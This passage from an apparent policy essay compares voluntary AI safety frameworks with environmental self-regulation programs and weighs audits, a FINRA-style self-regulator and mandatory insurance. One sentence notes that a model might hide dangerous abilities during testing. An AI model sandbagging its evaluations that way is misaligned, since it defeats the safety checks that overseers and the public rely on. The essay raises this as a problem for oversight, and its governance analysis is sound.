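Responsible Care suggests another reason for optimism, because it seems to have reduced accidents, though not routine pollution. AI frameworks are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and a serious accident would hurt the company responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such an accident could also devastate the rest of the industry by destroying public trust, but acknowledges that this shared risk encourages free-riding.

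### Reasons for less

AI companies write their own promises, whereas the EPA chose the chemicals and the national target for the 33/50 program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power. It also finds that outsiders have done little to assess compliance, partly because no standard audit exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability. California's new law already made that claim an overstatement when the paper appeared in April 2026, and METR's reviews have weakened the claim since.

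AI has nothing like the TRI, which is a more basic problem. Vidovic and Khanna expected voluntary reports on other pollutants to be as biased as those in the 1605(b) registry. The nearest AI equivalents to the TRI, both mentioned by GovAI, are the catastrophic risk reports that California's law requires every quarter and the safety reports under the EU code. These reports contain companies' judgments about their own models rather than a quantity researchers can compare across companies and years.

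Measuring AI risk would be hard even with full access. Stelling and colleagues warn that a model might hide dangerous abilities during a test, a problem inspectors don't face when they measure a toxic chemical.

Competition also makes delay more harmful to a company than it was in most of the environmental programs. A factory usually kept its market if it cut its solvent emissions a year before its rivals did. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without help from regulators. They have an interest in saying so, but the model above supports their claim if their rivals really are close behind.

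Perhaps the most important difference from environmental programs is that the worst harms from AI may be rare and catastrophic. Researchers could compare emissions every year, but a safety framework can be failing for years without any visible result. If a catastrophe has the same independent 1% chance of happening each year, three years will pass without one 97% of the time. If the annual chance is 10%, the figure is still 73%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without a catastrophe can rule out only annual risks above about 63%. The absence of a major accident since the first frameworks in 2023 is therefore very little evidence of whether they work.

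Smaller incidents are more informative. The chemical industry counts leaks and fires as well as disasters, and breaches such as the one at Hugging Face could provide similar data for AI if companies reported them consistently. But small failures may predict large ones less well in AI, because a more capable model could fail in ways that earlier models never did.

A program's average effect across companies can also mislead when applied to AI safety. Cutting pollution at half of an industry's companies gives the environment about half the benefit, whereas if one AI company out of 12 releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the other 11 companies' precautions may not help much. Companies with no framework, or with the weakest ones, therefore matter more than their share of the industry suggests.

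### Do voluntary frameworks lead to law or delay it?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough for the most capable models but could help build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs. Later events support the second claim, because laws in California, New York and the EU draw on the companies' frameworks. Climate Leaders may have helped in a similar but smaller way by preparing its members for mandatory reporting. A published framework also makes it harder for other companies to say that testing for dangerous capabilities is impractical.

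The opposite argument is that voluntary programs reduce the pressure for law. Coglianese and Nash report the worry that such programs make it look as if someone is dealing with the problem, which lets politicians avoid difficult decisions. Many companies join to reduce the pressure for law, and after utilities missed the Climate Challenge target, they got more voluntary programs instead of rules.

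So far, the AI record fits the first argument better, at least outside the US federal government. Three jurisdictions passed laws within about two years of the first framework or soon after, and Thomas notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation. But a law built on voluntary frameworks can have the same weaknesses. If California fines companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves, cautious lawyers will advise them to make fewer promises. Nobody can tell whether the frameworks delayed stricter laws, because we don't know what legislators would have done without them.

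GovAI suggests judging companies' sincerity by whether they push for rules that bind everyone. If Anthropic believes competition prevents it from acting alone, by its own logic it should push harder for such rules. GovAI acknowledges that the company has taken some steps to do so but considers them insufficient.

### Proposals for checks and penalties

Outside checks are the most common proposal, but their record is mixed. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found only 14 studies that used credible methods to evaluate eco-certification, and six of them showed a benefit. Responsible Care's audits had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

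A likely reason is that auditors often check procedures instead of results, as Harrison also found in the Canadian version of Responsible Care. Stelling and colleagues found the same limit in the version of Anthropic's policy that they graded. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The environmental results suggest that such reviews will change little. METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is more promising because METR examined whether the company's conclusions were right, though this work still depends on the company's consent.

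Some kinds of checking need a trusted outside institution to certify the results, and none exists yet. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rates three of its mechanisms as blocked under pure self-regulation. Accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do the certifying, and an industry could set them up itself.

Thomas proposes an official self-regulator modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would require every large AI developer to join. The Frontier Model Forum would write the rules, subject to a new agency's approval, and could fine a member or suspend its model. Minor rule changes, such as updates to a test, could take effect immediately, but the agency could reverse them.

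This plan would address several weaknesses of the environmental programs. Companies could not avoid strict rules by leaving, and a company that delayed a model would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard. An exemption from antitrust law would let the companies coordinate. The main danger is that a dozen powerful companies would control their own regulator. Thomas would counter this with independent board members, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The plan also needs an act of Congress, so it is a proposal for regulation, with the industry writing the first draft of the rules.

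*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments could also require AI developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would set and check safety standards. It notes that the nuclear industry made its arrangements in reaction to events, and argues that AI companies could act before they have an accident like Three Mile Island. In the model above, a premium that rose with risk would increase *s*, the money a company saves by being careful. Thomas doubts that insurers could manage this alone. Private nuclear insurers together cover only $500 million per policy, far below the cost of a catastrophe, and cyber insurers took decades to improve their customers' security.

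A weaker version would reward companies that accept outside checks. California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, would license private organizations to verify AI companies and give verified companies some protection from liability. Thomas objects that companies could stay out. Mexico's Clean Industry Program is a partial precedent. Plants hired outside auditors, fixed the violations they found and were then exempt from inspections for two years. According to Coglianese and Nash, the program attracted dirtier plants that had already been fined. After the two years, members were as likely to be fined as non-members, which could mean that they had improved from a worse starting point or that the program had no lasting effect. An AI version would be easier to evaluate if the state recorded each company's incidents and test results before it joined.
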